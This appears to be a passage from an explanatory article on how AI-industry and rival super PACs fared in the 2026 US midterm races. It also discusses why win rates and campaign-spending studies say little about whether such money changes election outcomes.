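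| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races here, and Public First's won two of four. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit," although the group itself wants tougher rules.

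### What the wins and losses can show

Party affiliation explains these results better than AI-related spending does. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Democrats won six of the seven races in the table, regardless of which network had spent money there. Public First called the night "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama lost.

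Win rates are even less useful when a group chooses candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose a fund backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. If its money has no effect at all, it can still expect 43 wins out of 50, a success rate of 86%:

$40 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.50 = 43$

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates.

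Leading the Future began the year similarly. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group had won three out of three Republican primaries in March, in seats that all but guaranteed victory in November. One of the three was in North Carolina, where the candidate was evidently Buckhout, who lost.

Losses don't prove that the money failed either, since a fund may have narrowed a defeat. Experiments provide better evidence because campaigns can choose at random which voters to contact. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them in *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero, although they found that persuasion could work in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*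 (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, found larger effects in races for Congress than for president. Both results suggest that AI groups had the best chance of changing an outcome in primaries with little-known candidates, which is where they spent most of their money.

The groups may also care less about winning one seat than about intimidating other members of Congress. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said a major purpose of such spending was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on AI regulation. A table of wins and losses would not show whether a legislator had quietly dropped a bill to avoid an $8 million attack.

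That threat was probably weaker after November than before. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Candidates have also learned that they can attack opponents for having the industry's support, as Andrews did. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, and many members of the new Congress will face primaries in 2028.
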